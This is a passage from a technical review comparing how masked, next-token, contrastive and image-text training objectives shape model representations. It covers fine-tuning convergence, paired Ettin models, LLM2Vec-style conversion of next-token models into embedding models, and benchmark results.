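Li and colleagues score each combination by dividing its success rate by the product of the two original rates. This makes the results look better than they are, because the product of two rates below 100% is lower than either rate. On Wall, SigLIP followed by MAE scores 1.04 (0.50 / (0.86 × 0.56)), even though its 50% success rate is lower than the originals' 86% and 56%.

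The direction of the exchange matters on Wall. Li and colleagues attribute the failures with MAE in front to its weaker planning, but MAE alone still succeeded in 56% of attempts. The early layers of its predictor must have held enough information for that, but in a form that the later layers of the other two couldn't use, even after a small network translated it. DINOv2 and SigLIP also have different objectives, but they could exchange layers in both directions with moderate losses.

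### How far fine-tuning removes the differences

Supervised, contrastive and image-text models agree most on broad categories. Supervised and contrastive networks of the same design also have similar early and middle layers. They differ in the last layers, where each network adapts to its own loss, and in how they distinguish individual objects. MAE differs from early on from models trained to match altered copies of an image, and it keeps details of direction and position that they discard. Fine-tuning on labels mainly changes the final layers of a contrastive model, but it reorganises much of MAE.

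When Shekhar and colleagues fine-tuned MAE to classify ImageNet, its layers became highly similar to those of a MoCo-V3 model that had not been fine-tuned. The attention layers, which had differed most, became the most similar, but the late fully connected layers became less similar. Class information moved into the last layer, and adding features from earlier layers no longer helped a linear probe. The fine-tuned model also no longer encoded which way an object faces.

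Takahashi and colleagues found a smaller effect when they compared fine-tuned models with people. Fine-tuning raised MAE's correlation with human judgements from about 0.1 to 0.25, still well below the 0.4 of ordinary supervised models. SimCLR's correlation rose only from about 0.4 to 0.45, but two of its three fine-tuned versions went from matching individual objects at chance to matching about 10% of them. Labels therefore added fine distinctions that contrastive training had left out, but MAE remained different even after learning from the same labels.

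Fine-tuning and the world-model experiment both make models' representations more similar by training them on a shared second objective. This is weak evidence that the effects of different objectives disappear, since the models converge after they start to minimise the same kind of loss. Neither experiment tests whether scale alone would have the same effect, because only the DINOv2 encoder in Li and colleagues' study came in several sizes.

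## Text models trained with masked and next-token prediction

Masked and next-token prediction are easier to compare fairly than most vision objectives, because both need only plain text. Researchers can train two models with the same texts and network design and change little besides the loss, although only the masked model can read later words.

### How a word's vector changes with depth

In an early comparison, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained separate six-layer transformers on the same English sentences for next-token prediction, masked prediction, and translation into German or French. A translation model has a second network that produces the translation, so the researchers studied only the network that processes the English.

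They wanted to know how much the vector at a word's position still reveals about that word after each layer. They collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens, grouped them into 10,000 clusters, and estimated the mutual information between a token $w$ and its cluster $c$:

$$I = \sum_{w,c} P(w,c)\,\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

This is the average PMI of a token and a cluster. For two equally common words, it is 0.69 if the clusters separate them completely and 0 if the clusters mix them at random.

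In the next-token model, information about the current word fell from layer to layer as the vector turned from a record of that word into a prediction of the next one. It fell much less in the translation model, presumably because the second network needs the exact words. In the masked model it fell at first, while the vectors took in context, and then rose again in the top two layers, where the model has to restore the word. The vectors for "is", "are", "was" and "were" ended up mixed in the next-token and translation models but separate in the masked one.

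Voita and colleagues also compared the three models directly, which few later studies of text models have done. Applying an invertible linear transformation to a model's representations doesn't change their similarity score. Kornblith and colleagues' objection to such scores doesn't apply here, because Voita and colleagues used more than 100,000 tokens and only 512 neurons. Models trained for different tasks differed much more than models trained for the same task from different random starts. The masked and translation models were closer to each other than to the next-token model.

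A linear map therefore can't account for the differences between objectives. But some of the distance may come from comparing layers at equal depth, which makes two models look less alike than they are if they compute the same thing at different depths.

The 2019 results suggested why masked pretraining was then producing better vectors for other tasks than next-token pretraining. A next-token model's upper layers discard much of the information about the current and earlier words, and they have no access to later words.

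### Pairs of models at several sizes

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, repeated the comparison at a much larger scale with Ettin, a suite that pairs a masked model with a next-token model at each of six sizes. The two models in a pair have the same design, data and training recipe, and differ only in the loss and in whether they can read later words. The models trained on about 2 trillion tokens, except the 1-billion-parameter pair, which trained on a third as many.

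The table gives the masked model's score first and the next-token model's second. Classification is accuracy on MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Retrieval measures how high a model ranks the right passage for a search query, on a scale of 0 to 100. Both scores are from fine-tuned models. Generation is the average score on ten tests usually given to text generators.

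| Parameters | Classification | Retrieval | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 / 77.6 | 30.9 / 29.1 | 35.1 / 36.4 |
| 32 million | 83.4 / 80.4 | 35.1 / 32.9 | 36.6 / 38.7 |
| 68 million | 87.0 / 83.9 | 38.2 / 36.1 | 39.1 / 41.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 / 85.6 | 40.0 / 37.7 | 42.9 / 46.2 |
| 400 million | 91.3 / 88.2 | 42.2 / 39.9 | 48.2 / 53.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 / 89.9 | 43.4 / 41.7 | 50.7 / 59.0 |

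The masked model leads on classification and retrieval at every size, and the next-token model leads on generation. The gaps don't clearly shrink as the models get larger. In classification, the next-token model makes 9% more errors than the masked model at 17 million parameters and 23% more at 1 billion. In generation, the gap grows from 1.3 points to 8.3.

Part of the generation gap comes from how the masked models have to produce text. They get three hidden tokens at the end of the prompt, fill in the first, and repeat. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the masked model scored higher than the next-token model at 400 million parameters (35.6 vs. 33.6) but lower at 1 billion (37.3 vs. 39.7).

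Weller and colleagues also tested which pronouns masked and next-token models trained on the same data preferred in sentences about occupations. Both kinds favoured male pronouns, but the masked models chose gender-neutral ones more often. The test itself may contribute to this difference, because the masked models filled in a missing pronoun, while the next-token models chose among complete sentences by probability.

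Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models on up to 100 billion tokens of educational web text, then trained some of them further. They fine-tuned the models on 12 datasets, with five random seeds each. The table again lists the masked model first, in the version that hides 40% of tokens.

| Task | 210 million | 610 million | 1 billion |
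|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 84.9 / 82.8 | 87.0 / 83.6 | 88.2 / 82.7 |
| Recognising names in text | 92.1 / 92.2 | 92.2 / 92.7 | 92.5 / 92.5 |
| Answering questions from a passage | 49.4 / 39.3 | 62.8 / 42.1 | 70.3 / 44.5 |
| Retrieval | 75.8 / 72.8 | 79.6 / 76.2 | 80.0 / 78.7 |

How much the training objective matters depends heavily on the task. Masked and next-token models perform almost equally well at recognising names. The retrieval gap is smallest at the largest model size, while the gaps in classification and question answering grow with size. One dataset, ReCoRD, inflates the question-answering gap, since the next-token models scored below 5 on it at every size and the largest masked model scored 56. On SQuAD, a more ordinary test of finding an answer in a passage, the masked model scored 79.9 and the next-token model 70.5 at 1 billion parameters.

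The masked-prediction objective also varies with how much text is hidden. Among the 610-million-parameter models, retrieval scores ranged from 77.0 with 20% hidden to 79.6 with 50% hidden. This 2.6-point range is larger than the 0.8-point gap between the weakest masked model and the next-token model, which scored 76.2.

These scores are evidence against the idea that the objective only affects how quickly a model reaches the same result. At 610 million parameters, the next-token model led the masked one on retrieval after 2,000 training steps, 47.8 to 30.6, but by 40,000 steps the masked model led 79.3 to 76.1. Larger models might still converge, since a billion parameters is small for a language model. Task scores after fine-tuning also don't measure how similar two representations are, and neither study reports CKA or neighbour overlap between its masked and next-token models. Weller and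 colleagues released more than 200 checkpoints for each Ettin model, which would make that comparison possible.

### Switching objectives partway

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that next-token prediction is good preparation for masked prediction. They trained a 610-million-parameter model for 10,000 steps on next-token prediction and then for 32,000 on masked prediction. It scored higher than a model trained for all 42,000 steps on masked prediction in classification (87.9 vs. 87.0), named entity recognition (93.1 vs. 92.2) and question answering (67.8 vs. 62.8), and about the same in retrieval. Much of what a model learns by predicting the next token is evidently useful for predicting masked tokens, which would be unlikely if the two objectives led to unrelated representations.

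Weller and colleagues trained finished models under the other objective for 50 billion more tokens (a third of that at 1 billion parameters). To turn next-token models into masked ones, they used a variant of masked prediction that predicts a hidden token from the vector at the position before it, as next-token prediction does. The results at 400 million parameters were as follows.

| Training | Classification | Retrieval | Generation |
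|---|---|---|---|
| Masked only | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Next-token only | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Next-token, then masked | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| Masked, then next-token | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 |

Weller and colleagues conclude that further training doesn't make up for starting with the wrong objective. The evidence is clearest for classification, where masked training did not improve the next-token model. For retrieval, masked training closed about two thirds of the gap at this size and over 90% at 1 billion parameters. Next-token training closed less than a fifth of the masked model's generation gap at either size.

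Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got a different result for classification. They trained their finished 610-million-parameter models on masked prediction for 22,000 more steps, about 52 billion tokens. The next-token model's classification score rose from 83.6 to 88.4, compared with 87.5 for the masked model after the same extra training. The next-token model also matched the masked model in retrieval and came within about a point of it in question answering.

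Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other study's shorter pretraining. A model learns from every token in next-token prediction but only from the hidden ones in masked prediction, so after 100 billion tokens the masked model may not have caught up. Further training of about 50 billion tokens was also half as long as pretraining in the study that used 100 billion tokens, but only a fortieth as long in the one that used 2 trillion. A model might lose the effects of its first objective if it trained on the second for long enough, but neither study tested this by varying the amount of further training at the larger scale.

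### The loss or the context

Both studies changed the loss and the visible context together, so neither shows which change produces the gaps. The two are also hard to separate in principle, because a next-token model trained with two-sided attention would copy the next token from its input instead of learning to predict it.

The 2019 translation model partly avoids this problem because it reads both sides but doesn't fill gaps. It was closer to the masked model than to the next-token one, which could mean that two-sided context accounts for much of the difference. Voita and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that translation and masked prediction both require a vector that identifies the current word, while next-token prediction requires one that predicts the following word. Their data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

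Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave every model two-sided attention during fine-tuning, so the next-token models could read later words too, but they had at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples to learn to use them. Context may explain the lack of a gap in recognising names, since the name itself and the words before it may often be enough. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

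Diffusion language models provide evidence at a larger scale. They learn by masked prediction. For each text, training picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $t$, and divides the loss on the hidden tokens by $t$, so that lightly and heavily masked texts count about equally. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and uncovers them step by step. In *Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned one such model, DREAM-7B, into an embedding model by averaging its token vectors and fine-tuning it contrastively on 10,000 to 16,000 examples. They did the same with next-token models of similar size.

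The diffusion model scored 62.2 on searching long documents. The most telling comparison is with Qwen2.5-7B, the next-token model that DREAM's developers started from, which scored 52.8, or 55.9 after brief extra training to adapt it to two-sided attention. The 20-point advantage that Zhang and colleagues highlight is over a different model, Llama 3. The diffusion model also did better at finding questions that rely on the same theorem, 48.3 to 40.2. On a general benchmark of mostly short texts, it scored about the same as the next-token models.

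DREAM was trained on 580 billion more tokens than Qwen2.5, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Zhang and colleagues think those tokens mainly changed how the model generates text and added little knowledge, since Qwen2.5 had already been trained on trillions. If they are right, the advantage on long texts comes from practice with two-sided context, from the masked loss, or from both.

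They also switched off attention to later words at test time. On the theorem questions, the diffusion model fell from 48.3 to 0.7, and Mistral, a next-token model, fell from 33.7 to 9.6. Both had been fine-tuned with two-sided attention, and losing it would probably hurt any model fine-tuned that way. But on a coding task, the diffusion model hardly changed and Mistral improved from 20.7 to 34.9, although the answer key for that task is noisy. Mistral's improvement suggests that the direction in which a model read during pretraining still affects its vectors after fine-tuning.

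### Translating between embedding spaces

Task scores can't show whether two models arrange texts in the same way. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested this by trying to translate the vectors of one embedding model into those of another. Their method, vec2vec, uses a million vectors from each model, computed from different texts, and has to find the correspondence from the shapes of the two clouds of points. Takahashi and colleagues had also matched human and model distances without labels, but their two sets contained the same objects.

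The translation from model 1 to model 2 has three steps:

$$F_1 = B_2 \circ T \circ A_1$$

$A_1$ moves a vector from model 1 into a shared space, $T$ is a network common to both directions, and $B_2$ moves the result into the space of model 2. $F_2$ does the reverse. Training penalises $F_1$ and $F_2$ for breaking several conditions. A vector translated into the other model's space and back should be unchanged, and so should one moved into the shared space and directly back. The dot products between translated vectors should match those between the originals. A second network also learns to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Without this last penalty, the translator could satisfy the others while placing the vectors in the wrong part of the target space.

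Jha and colleagues translated vectors between five text models, in all 20 directions, for unseen passages from the same source as the training text. The translated vector was closer to the right target than to any of 8,191 others for 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the direction.

In six of the 20 directions, the right target could be found at least 99% of the time without translating the vectors. These six are between the three models built on BERT, which presumably kept some of BERT's coordinates. In the other 14, the success rate without translation was zero. Success with translation in those directions is therefore strong evidence of a common shape, since the method had no other information to use.

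It is weak evidence about objectives, however, because Jha and colleagues mostly tested models "trained with the same objective and modality", as their hypothesis specifies. The five models started from BERT, RoBERTa or T5, which all learned by filling in hidden text, and were then trained contrastively. They tested Qwen, which started from a next-token model, in only one pair because of the computation required.

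The agreement also becomes less precise on unfamiliar texts. On medical records, translation from GTR, the T5-based model, to the BERT-based E5 found the right target for only 1% of texts, even though the average cosine similarity between translation and target was 0.82. Medical records resemble one another, so a translated vector can be near its target and still be closer to hundreds of wrong records. A larger collection of ordinary texts could cause the same problem, as larger galleries did for images and captions in the tests by Koepke and colleagues, by whose standards 8,192 candidates is a small gallery.

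Another obstacle to larger tests is that the training procedure is unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several random starts and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) proposes using linear transformations to scale up the alignment. If a linear map is enough, the spaces would be related in the simple way that the linear identifiability theorem describes, although that theorem requires models to make the same predictions, which these embedding models don't.

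## Turning next-token models into text embedding models

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search engines and other programs compare with the vectors of other texts. For years developers built these models from BERT and other encoders that read in both directions. More recently they have started from large next-token models, and converting one can take less than five hours on a single GPU. If so little training is enough, next-token prediction may already teach a model nearly everything an embedding model needs, which would support the view that the training objective hardly matters.

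### Why next-token models seemed unsuitable

Next-token models apply a causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later tokens. So in "The keys on the table were mine", only the vector at "mine" can depend on the whole sentence.

In *LLM2Vec*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) suspect that developers were slow to use next-token models for embedding partly because of the causal attention mask. In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) also blame the training objective, which wasn't designed to produce a vector for a whole text.

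Text embedding models are usually tested on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), whose English part averages scores from 56 datasets covering search, similarity, clustering, classification and related tasks. Without any conversion, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 44.5 and a 1.3-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 35.1. BERT, which reads text in both directions, scored only 38.3, so poor text vectors are not unique to next-token models.

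### The three steps of LLM2Vec

BehnamGhader and colleagues convert a next-token model into a text embedding model in three steps. They first remove the causal mask, so that every token's vector can depend on every other token. This requires no training, but the model was never trained to use later tokens.

They then train it on masked next-token prediction, the variant that Weller and colleagues also used on their next-token models. If "table" is hidden in the sentence above, the model predicts it from the vector at "the", because next-token training has already taught it to predict each token from the position before it.

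The last step is contrastive training with SimCSE, a method that needs no labelled pairs. Each sentence goes through the model twice, and dropout sets a different random 30% of activations to zero each time. The two slightly different vectors for a sentence count as a match, and the other sentences in the batch count as mismatches.

Both training steps use English Wikipedia, which the models had presumably already seen in pretraining. BehnamGhader and colleagues chose it so that the steps would teach the model to use later tokens and build text vectors, but no new knowledge. They left the original parameters fixed and trained only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the masked step ran for 1,000 updates on 32 passages each, which took 100 minutes on one A100 GPU. The contrastive step ran for another 1,000 updates on 128 sentences each, which took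 three hours.

These are the MTEB scores.

| Stage | LLaMA 1.3B | LLaMA-2 7B | Mistral 7B | LLaMA-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconverted | 35.1 | 44.5 | 42.5 | 44.0 |
| Mask lifted and masked training | 41.4 | 45.7 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Contrastive training added | 49.4 | 55.4 | 56.8 | 56.2 |

Conversion raised Mistral's retrieval score from 10.4 to 38.1 and its similarity score from 58.6 to 78.5, but its classification score only from 71.1 to 74.1. Retrieval and similarity scores depend directly on distances between vectors, while MTEB tests classification by training a small classifier on the vectors. This suggests that conversion mostly made existing information more prominent.

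BehnamGhader and colleagues also tried the steps separately, on 15 of the MTEB datasets. The table gives the best score for each setup.

| Setup | LLaMA 1.3B | LLaMA-2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconverted | 35.0 | 47.9 | 44.0 |
| Mask lifted | 30.3 | 38.2 | 50.1 |
| Mask lifted, masked training | 42.1 | 48.0 | 53.9 |
| Mask kept, contrastive training | 47.1 | 53.6 | 54.0 |
| Mask lifted, contrastive training | 44.8 | 44.1 | 60.3 |
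| All three steps | 52.4 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

In all three models, contrastive training with the causal mask in place did at least as well as removing the mask and training on masked prediction. The effect of each step also depends on the other. In LLaMA-2, removing the mask and training on masked prediction added almost nothing alone, contrastive training alone added 5.7 points, and the two together added 11.1.

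### How little Mistral-7B changed

Removing the mask without training lowered the LLaMA models' scores, as expected, but raised Mistral's. To find out why, BehnamGhader and colleagues gave each model a Wikipedia paragraph with and without the mask, then computed the cosine similarity between each token's two vectors at every layer. The vectors can be compared directly because both come from the same network. The similarity was low across almost all layers and positions in the LLaMA models but very high throughout in Mistral. Other paragraphs and other versions of Mistral gave the same result.

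BehnamGhader and colleagues speculate that Mistral's developers trained it partly with attention in both directions, perhaps through prefix language modelling, in which the model reads the first part of a text both ways and predicts the rest. If they are right, Mistral isn't a pure next-token model, and its easy conversion is weak evidence about what models learn from next-token prediction. The LLaMA models are a better test, and they needed the masked step. LLaMA-3's score on the full benchmark fell from 44.0 to 30.6 when it was given attention in both directions without further training.

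A change can also be important even when cosine similarity stays high. With the same plain averaging of token vectors, removing the mask raised Mistral's score on the 15 datasets from 43.0 to 50.1. If all of a model's vectors share one large component, that component can keep the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors near 1 while smaller components change in ways that affect search.

### From many token vectors to one

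Converting a model also requires a rule for combining token vectors, called pooling. Nie and colleagues write the common rules as one weighted sum,

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{l}\alpha_j h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the vector of token $j$ and $l$ is the number of tokens. Mean pooling gives every token the weight $1/l$. Last-token pooling gives the last token a weight of 1 and the others 0. Weighted mean pooling uses $\alpha_j = j/(1+2+\dots+l)$, so the weights for a text of four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Under a causal mask this favours the tokens that depend on more of the text.

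A variant of last-token pooling appends an end-of-sequence token and uses its vector. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) found that this consistently did worse than using the text's own last token when the model had not been converted into an embedding model. In training data, what follows the end of a text may have little to do with it, so the vector there is less likely to describe the text.

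The best rule changes with conversion. These are Mistral's scores on the 15 datasets.

| Stage | End-of-sequence token | Mean | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconverted | 22.1 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Mask kept, contrastive training | 34.6 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| All three steps | 53.7 | 60.5 | 57.6 |

Once every token can depend on the whole text, there is no reason to give later tokens more weight, and the plain mean does best. The choice of pooling rule changes the unconverted model's score by more than 20 points, so claims about how well "the model's representation" works are partly about the pooling rule.

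### Training on labelled pairs

Most embedding models in use also go through supervised contrastive training, which uses matching pairs of texts from people or existing datasets. BehnamGhader and colleagues used about 1.5 million examples, mostly questions paired with passages that answer them. The mismatches include hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant but aren't.

This training nearly erased the benefit of the three earlier steps. Before it, Mistral scored 42.5 without those steps and 56.8 with them. After it, a Mistral that kept its causal mask scored 63.2, and one that first had masked training scored 64.8. Across the four models, the advantage from masked training was only 1.1 to 1.6 points. The choice of training pairs matters about as much. A Mistral model from the E5 family scored 64.6 when trained on public data and 66.6 when non-public data was added.

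Models also learn the conventions of particular datasets from labelled pairs. The training data included material from five of MTEB's 15 retrieval datasets, though not their test questions. The supervised Mistral scored higher than the unsupervised version by an average of about 24 points on those five and 15 on the other ten. On FEVER, which tests finding evidence that supports or refutes a claim, the score rose from 45.1 to 89.4. Most of the gain carries over to new datasets, so the model learns something general about which texts belong together, but it learns this from the pairs and not from next-token prediction.

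### Keeping the causal mask

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causal2Vec* that removing the causal mask can damage what a model learned in pretraining, because the model was pretrained with the mask in place. In their tests, every model except Mistral did worse after supervised contrastive training with the mask removed than with it kept. BehnamGhader and colleagues found the opposite, probably because they added the masked-prediction step, which trains a model to use context from both directions.

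Causal2Vec keeps the causal mask and places a summary of the whole text before the text as an extra token. A small bidirectional encoder, E5-base with 110 million parameters, turns the text into one vector, and a small trained network converts this vector to the size the large model expects. Every later token can then use the summary without attending to the tokens that follow it. The final embedding concatenates the large model's vectors for the extra token and the end-of-sequence token.

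On the full benchmark, with the same public training data, Causal2Vec scored 66.1 with Mistral and 64.9 with LLaMA-2, compared with 64.8 and 64.1 for LLM2Vec. On a subset of 30 datasets, the extra token and the joined vector together raised ordinary Mistral's score by about one point. The two changes also made the model less sensitive to the end of the text. When Lin and colleagues appended irrelevant text, last-token pooling lost 6.2 points and Causal2Vec lost 4.9.

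The summary comes from a BERT-type encoder that had already been trained contrastively, so the method doesn't show that next-token prediction alone is enough. That encoder scores 61.0 on MTEB by itself. Adding a 7-billion-parameter language model, more than 60 times as large as the encoder, raises the score by only about five points.

### Removing layers

Voita and colleagues found that a next-token model's upper layers increasingly focus on predicting the next word, which an embedding model doesn't need to do. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024) therefore deleted the last layers of four language models and trained the remaining layers on labelled pairs for 1,000 steps. They kept the causal mask and used weighted mean pooling.

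To choose where to cut, they computed the contrastive loss of every layer's vectors in the unconverted models on 1,280 training examples. In all four models the loss fell over the first five to ten layers, rose until about layer 15, fell again until layers 22 to 25, and rose at the end. They made two versions of each model, one cut at the layer with the lowest loss in the upper half and the other at the layer with the lowest loss in the lower half. The scores below are for the 15 datasets, with the number of layers in brackets.

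| Model | All layers | Light cut | Heavy cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 65.0 (32) | 63.5 (25) | 58.1 (5) |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2 (32) | 63.1 (22) | 59.0 (8) |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.2 (28) | 64.5 (25) | 60.9 (10) |
| Phi-3 4B | 61.8 (32) | 61.7 (25) | 55.5 (8) |

D K and colleagues suggest that the final layers mainly turn a representation into probabilities for the next token. Earlier work found that a shortened model needs the final layer to generate text, but here that layer was dispensable. If they are right, some of what the objective adds is in the last few layers, where developers can remove it.

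The evidence for that interpretation is indirect. Contrastive training came after the layers were removed and may have repaired any damage. Earlier work had also found that the last layers are the best ones to drop from BERT-like models, so next-token models aren't the only ones with dispensable late layers.

### Where converted models stand in 2026

Converted next-token models now rank among the best embedding models. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared 26 embedding models on 37 tasks drawn from MTEB. Its scores aren't comparable with those above, because the tasks and test sets differ. Octen-8B came first with 77.2, followed by Qwen3-Embedding-8B with 77.0 and Qwen3-Embedding-4B with 75.9. Both Qwen3 models started as next-token models, as did SFR-Embedding-2, which ranked lower in the top ten. Multilingual E5 and BGE-M3, which started as bidirectional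 encoders, were also tested but didn't reach the top ten.

This ranking is weak evidence about the effect of the objective, because the models also differ in size and data. According to Lin and colleagues, the Qwen3 embedding models rely on large amounts of non-public or synthetic training data. Larger models don't always rank higher, since a Jina model with 596 million parameters scored 74.4 and SFR-Embedding-2, with 7.1 billion, scored 73.9.

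El Assadi and colleagues also gave the tasks to ordinary language models as written prompts. The table compares the best embedding model in each category with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best language model overall.

| Category | Best embedding model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 90.8 | 85.2 |
| Pair classification | 87.1 | 83.2 |
| Similarity | 88.8 | 88.5 |
| Clustering | 66.7 | 66.6 |
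| Retrieval | 56.0 | 64.5 |

The classification gap is partly due to the test setup, because the embedding models could use labelled examples and Gemini got none. In retrieval, Gemini could read the whole collection of 82 to 415 documents together with the question, while an embedding model has to compute each document's vector before the question is available.

### Whether the knowledge was already there

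BehnamGhader and colleagues conclude that "only very little adaptation is required to reveal this ability". In one of several supporting tests, they trained linear probes on frozen vectors to recognise names, parts of speech and phrases. Unconverted LLaMA-2 scored 96.6, 91.5 and 88.2, while the bidirectional encoder DeBERTa-v3-large scored 95.0, 86.5 and 85.7. LLaMA-2 is much larger and was trained on more text, so these scores don't show that next-token training is better, but they do show that a next-token model's vectors hold plenty of information about words in context.

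Nie and colleagues looked for the same thing in whole-text vectors. They multiplied a text's vector by the matrix a language model uses to score possible next tokens, and checked which tokens scored highest. For the question "What diseases are parrots prone to?", a converted model's top tokens included "disease", "birds" and "suscept". Vectors from unconverted models also matched tokens in the text, but mostly uninformative ones such as "and" and "the".

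They then compared the vectors before and after conversion along the principal components, the main directions in which the original vectors extend. The average change was by far the largest along the first component, where most converted models had much smaller values than before. When the researchers adjusted only that component by hand, the vectors lined up with informative tokens much as they do after training.

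A large first component can make a search engine return the wrong text even when the other components contain the information needed to find the right one. Suppose a query's vector is (10, 1, 0), a relevant text's is (4, 0.8, 0.6) and an irrelevant text's is (10, 0, 1). The query's cosine similarity is 0.985 with the relevant text and 0.990 with the irrelevant one, so the search returns the irrelevant text. If we set the first component to zero in all three vectors, the similarities become 0.8 and 0.

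This account of conversion is probably too simple. Nie and colleagues averaged signed changes over texts, so a component that rises for half the texts and falls for the other half would seem not to change. Also, the first component grew slightly in GritLM, a Mistral model trained on a contrastive objective and next-token prediction together. Yet with public data GritLM scored 64.7 on MTEB, about the same as LLM2Vec. Shrinking the first component is evidently one way to get good embeddings, but not a necessary one.

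Other ways of using unconverted models recover only part of the gain. PromptEOL prompts the model for a sentence's meaning "in one word" and uses the vector at the end of the prompt, so that predicting the next token becomes a kind of summary. Nie and colleagues judge that such prompts give limited improvement. *LLMs are Also Effective Embedding Models* (2024), a survey, likewise finds prompted embeddings useful but reports that tuning on paired text gets more out of the models.

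A method called Echo feeds the text in twice and pools over the second copy, where every token can draw on the full text. It raised MTEB scores by 0.8 to 7.8 points without any training. Adding contrastive training to models that could already read in both directions raised scores by 7.4 to 9.7 points. So lack of access to later words is only part of the problem with an unconverted model's vectors.

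### A conversion is a change of objective

LLM2Vec takes a next-token model and trains it on masked prediction, then on a contrastive loss. The final model has therefore been trained on three of the four kinds of objective compared here, so a good score for it can't show that next-token prediction alone leads to the same representation as the others.

Contrastive training with SimCSE raised BERT's MTEB score by 7.1 points, from 38.3 to 45.5, about as much as it raised the scores of the next-token models. Masked and next-token prediction seem to share a limitation, since neither trains the distance between two whole texts to reflect how related they are. In this respect, the two objectives resemble each other more than either resembles contrastive learning.

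Converting Mistral into an embedding model took few examples but nearly quadrupled its retrieval score, which means that it changed which texts are close to each other. Even if the converted model holds the same information as the original, the geometry of its representations is different.

The contrastive loss may not be essential. *Text2Token* (2025) trains text vectors to predict tokens rather than to match pairs of texts, and reports changes similar to those in LLM2Vec. After training, the highest-scoring tokens for a text include important words from it and related words that it doesn't contain. The common factor among the successful methods may be training one vector to represent a whole text.

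Converted models also keep traces of their original training. In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) tracked the vectors of 31 models through their layers on 30 MTEB tasks. They measured the main directions in which the vectors vary at each layer, how sharply the path of those directions bends across layers, and how many of its nearest neighbours a text keeps from one layer to the next.

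| Measure | Bidirectional encoders trained for embedding | Converted next-token models | Unconverted next-token models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the sharpest bend (0 = first layer, 1 = last) | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Increase in kept neighbours, early to late layers | 0.015 | 0.144 | 0.121 |
| Average movement per layer, retrieval tasks | 12.7 | 12.6 | 8.0 |

Converted models change their vectors at depths similar to unconverted models, but by amounts similar to the encoders. The amounts are less reliable than the depths, because the distance measure adds up one angle for each direction needed to describe the final layer, and the number of directions varies between models. The encoders also differ from the other two groups in size, data and attention, so the objective may not be the cause of the difference in depth. But contrastive training didn't make all embedding models change their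 vectors at the same depths.

### What the benchmarks measure

The inference from easy conversion also assumes that a high embedding score reflects what a model knows about the world. MTEB mostly tests whether a model places the right texts near each other, and the people who built its datasets defined the right texts differently for different tasks. In the similarity tasks, a text's neighbours should mean the same thing, while in ArguAna the right neighbour of a claim is a document that refutes it. Developers often handle this by putting an instruction before the query, so the same text can have a different vector for each task.

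Much of the benchmark also requires little knowledge. Nie and colleagues built a search method that represents each document only by the tokens its vector matches best. This method kept over 80% of the original model's performance. A version of LLaMA-3 cut to five layers lost only 6.9 of its 65 points. GTE-small, an encoder with 33 million parameters, scored 61.4 on the full benchmark, while a converted LLaMA with 1.3 billion parameters scored 61.9.

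Searches that require reasoning separate the models more clearly. El Assadi and colleagues tested a strong embedding model on BRIGHT, a benchmark of such queries, and it scored 22.3. When a language model reordered its results, the score rose to 35.1. On BEIR, where queries are closer to ordinary web search, the embedding model alone scored 63.1, and no model's reordered results scored higher. A language model may therefore have knowledge and reasoning that aren't available from a single vector computed before the query arrives.

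To find out how much the original objective mattered, researchers would have to convert matched masked and next-token models in the same way. The closest comparison uses paired models that Weller and colleagues trained from scratch, in which the masked model kept its lead in retrieval, but the largest of these has a billion parameters. The conversion studies mostly use models with four to eight billion parameters, and none includes a masked model of that size for comparison.

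## Gaps that an objective leaves behind

Average scores on search or classification can hide particular weaknesses, and researchers attribute a weakness to each of the four families of objective. CLIP gives nearly the same vector to some photographs that look quite different. Next-token models can learn that A is B without learning that B is A. A simple classifier performs worse on a masked image model's vectors than on a contrastive model's. Joint-embedding predictors can favour features that stay the same over time. In each case, the cause might instead be the data, the network or the way researchers read the vectors.

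### Photographs that CLIP confuses

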